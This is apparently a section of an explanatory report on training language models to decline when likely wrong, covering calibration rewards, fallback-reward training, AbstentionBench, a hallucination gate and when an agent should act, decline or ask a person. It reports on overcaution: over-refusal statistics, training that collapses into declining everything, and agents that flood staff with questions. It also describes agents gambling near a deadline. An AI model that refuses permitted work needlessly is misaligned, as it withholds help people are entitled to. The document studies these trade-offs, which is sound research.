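| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 53 | 40 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 37 | 46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the gap on the training task, with little loss of accuracy. Prompting the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its gap only from 37 points to 34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

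The remaining 21-point gap on unfamiliar questions is a serious limit. Someone still has to choose the confidence below which the system declines to answer, and a 90% threshold means little if answers given with that confidence are right only 70% of the time. The trained model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

### Rewarding a safe fallback

Developers can reward a model for declining without asking it to state its confidence. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and an amount c in between for a "fallback", a safe alternative such as declining to answer or undoing a change. Trying is then worthwhile only when the chance of success exceeds c, which is the same break-even point as with the penalties above.

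Standard reinforcement learning often fails with this reward. Early in training, a model rarely succeeds, so a sure reward for falling back looks better than trying. Once it falls back nearly every time, it makes too few attempts to discover that it could do better. In a maze with a distant goal and an easily reached safe square, agents trained with two standard methods soon learned to go to the safe square every time when the fallback reward c was 0.4. When c was 0.1, agents trained with one of the methods almost entirely stopped falling back.

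Arora and colleagues' method, GracefulRL, replaces the average reward with a different objective. If S is the probability of success on a task and E the probability of an error, it maximises (1 − c) ln S + c ln(1 − E). The logarithm of S falls without limit as success becomes rare, which makes it very costly to stop trying. Here are two invented models with c = 0.4:

| Model | Success | Fallback | Error | Average reward | GracefulRL objective |
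|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always falls back | 1% | 98% | 1% | 0.40 | −2.77 |
| Often tries | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0.36 | −1.17 |

The average reward favours the model that has almost given up, while the new objective favours the one that keeps trying.

The model attempts each task several times, and the training gives rare successes extra weight. Suppose ten attempts produce one success, six fallbacks and three errors. With c = 0.4, and leaving out a small smoothing term, the success gets a weight of 0.6/1 + 0.4/7, or 0.66. Each fallback gets 0.4/7, or 0.06, and each error gets 0. A success therefore counts about 11 times as much as a fallback, compared with 2.5 times under the plain reward. The algorithm then makes attempts with above-average weights more likely.

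For maths problems, the researchers trained two small Qwen3 models at five levels of caution (c), each with its own instruction. The instruction was "Be very optimistic and always attempt an answer, even if you are unsure" at c = 0 and "Be quite careful and avoid guessing" at c = 0.8. On AIME, a hard American maths competition, the 4-billion-parameter model's error rate fell from 79.1% at the most optimistic setting to 8.9% at the most cautious, while the share of problems it solved fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

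The cautious model must have declined at least 73% of the problems. Declining that many at random would have lowered its success rate by about 15 points instead of 3, so it tended to decline the problems it was more likely to get wrong. At every level of caution, it also made fewer errors for a given success rate than a model trained with RLCR that declined whenever its confidence fell below a threshold.

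The model was still overconfident by the standard of its own reward. It solved at most 17.8% of the problems and got 8.9% wrong, so at most two-thirds of its answers were right. Because declining earned a reward of c = 0.8, answering was worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 80%. The model earned at most 0.76 per problem, less than the 0.80 it would have earned by declining them all.

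The objective may be part of the reason. If a model's attempts at a problem succeed half the time, the plain reward with c = 0.8 is highest when the model never tries, while the GracefulRL objective is highest when it tries 40% of the time. Few developers would prefer a model that declines everything, so it makes sense to treat c as a way to adjust the model's caution, not as a precise measure of how bad an error is.

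### Does reasoning training still make abstention worse?

Kirichenko and colleagues introduced AbstentionBench in 2025 to test whether models decline questions that are unanswerable, lack necessary details or rest on a false premise. They found that training models to reason often made them worse at declining. Damani and colleagues cite this finding and similarly report that ordinary reinforcement learning widened the gap between confidence and accuracy on unfamiliar questions from 40 points to 46.

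The reward seems to be the cause, because reasoning training with a different reward can help. Arora and colleagues tested their 4-billion-parameter maths model on AbstentionBench without further training, using F1, which is high only if a model declines most of the questions it should and few of the others. The model scored 0.472 at c = 0.2 and 0.677 at c = 0.8, compared with 0.590 for a standard chat model of the same size. When a model trained only for right answers got stuck, it wrote in its reasoning that it would guess, while the GracefulRL model wrote that it wasn't confident and answered "I don't know".

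The evidence on leading models is mixed. The four models that scored below zero in Kalai and colleagues' test were from late 2025, and some newer models rejected every impossible problem in Yang and Wang's engineering test. But the engineering test covered one narrow kind of flaw, so it doesn't show how the newest models handle the wider range of questions in AbstentionBench.

A model that declines too often withholds answers it would have got right, and how many depends heavily on how hard the questions are. The cautious maths model would have solved only about 4% of the AIME problems it declined, while the models in Şenol's test of self-questioning would have correctly answered 69% of the questions they declined. Most of this difference comes from the difficulty of the questions. The small maths model failed 79% of AIME problems when it tried them all, so even random refusals would mostly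 have avoided errors, whereas the models in Şenol's test were usually right to begin with.

The share of needless refusals fell slightly, from 69% to 64%, when Şenol had the models judge only the information essential to an answer and ignore supporting details.

### Being sure of an absurd answer

All these methods teach a model to decline when it is likely to be wrong, but a model can be confident in an absurd answer. The agent that added up half a table had good reason to be confident in its arithmetic. A model can also be unsure about a sensible decision. If a shop agent can't tell which of two good suppliers will deliver sooner, declining to order from either would be a false alarm.

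A well-calibrated model can still give absurd answers with high confidence, because calibration describes averages. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at 95% confidence and 950 are right. The 50 wrong answers could all be of one kind, such as advice to walk to the car wash to get a car washed, and the stated confidence wouldn't distinguish them from the right ones.

*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) illustrates this with a small test of three older OpenAI models. A software gate scored each answer from 0 to 1 on agreement among three samples, stability when the question was reworded, and overlap with the supplied text. It blocked the answer if the average score was below 0.45.

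When two supplied sources contradicted each other, the right response was to decline, but GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini often picked one and repeated it. The gate let through 7 of 10 such answers. Marks of 0.67, 0.46 and 0.26, which average 0.463, were enough to pass. Like the advice to put glue on pizza, these answers were consistent and had a source.

Instructing the two models to decline when the evidence was insufficient was enough to catch all ten conflicts, but it also made each model decline one of ten answerable questions. These rates are rough because there were only ten questions of each kind. The instruction made the models consider the evidence as well as their own consistency, so it caught cases that the gate missed.

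Abstention training could teach the same thing if its examples included absurd answers and its scorer counted them as errors. For example, a model trained on orders for kitchens with and without a stove might become less sure about buying eggs for a kitchen that lacks one. The training methods above all used questions with known answers, which a program can grade, rather than paired cases like these.

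### Declining to act, or asking first

Deciding whether to decline is harder when a model takes a series of actions, because each one affects the next. Arora and colleagues tested this with Minesweeper, where a player uncovers squares on a grid and loses by hitting a hidden mine. They gave a 4-billion-parameter language model 12 turns. Clearing the board counted as success, and avoiding the mines without clearing it counted as a fallback. The table gives the results on 500 new puzzles.

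| Training | Cleared the board | Hit a mine | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for success only | 67.4% | 17.0% | 15.6% |
| GracefulRL, c = 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% | 20.6% |
| GracefulRL, c = 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% | 16.6% |
| GracefulRL, c = 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% | 20.8% |
| Standard method, c = 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At c = 0.5, the agent hit far fewer mines and cleared more boards. Arora and colleagues suggest that caution kept it in positions where it could still clear the board. The agent trained only for success hit most of its mines late in the game, when only a gamble could still earn a reward. An agent rewarded only for finishing a job could have the same incentive to gamble as its deadline approaches.

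Minesweeper is an easier setting for an agent than a café in two ways. The game reports every mine immediately, while a café agent might not learn that its order was absurd until the delivery arrives. The game's fallback is also harmless by definition, whereas a café agent that stops reordering bread leaves customers without sandwiches. Arora and colleagues note that it can be hard to specify a suitable fallback, and they did not test coding agents or long jobs.

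The right confidence threshold also varies by action. If a correct action gains g and a wrong one loses l, acting beats doing nothing only when the chance of being right exceeds l/(g + l). For a café order that would earn $20 if sensible and waste $60 if not, the threshold is 75%. For a command that saves $20 of work but could destroy $20,000 of records, it is 99.9%. It would take thousands of graded decisions to show that an agent claiming 99.9% confidence is right that often, rather than 99% of the time.

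Asking a person is often better than doing nothing. Arora and colleagues list informing the user and handing over the task among the possible fallbacks, but they did not train an agent to do either. If a question takes k worth of someone's time and always leads to the right action, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds k/(g + l), so training should probably reward asking in those cases. If checking the $20 order takes $2 worth of a barista's time, the agent should ask unless it is at least 97.5% sure, compared with 75% when the alternative is dropping the order.

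An agent that is 95% sure of each of 100 daily orders would therefore ask about all of them. By the end of the week, the baristas might approve its questions without reading them, as physicians do with needless drug alerts. If they catch only half of the bad orders, asking is worthwhile only when the chance of a mistake exceeds 5%. A reward for asking that ignores this would train the agent to overload the baristas with questions.

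An agent that is certain an absurd order is right won't ask about it. A fixed rule can cover some of those cases, such as requiring approval for any ingredient the café has never bought before. That rule would have stopped the order for 120 eggs however sure Mona was, but Mona placed it in the café's first week, when the rule would have flagged nearly everything else too.
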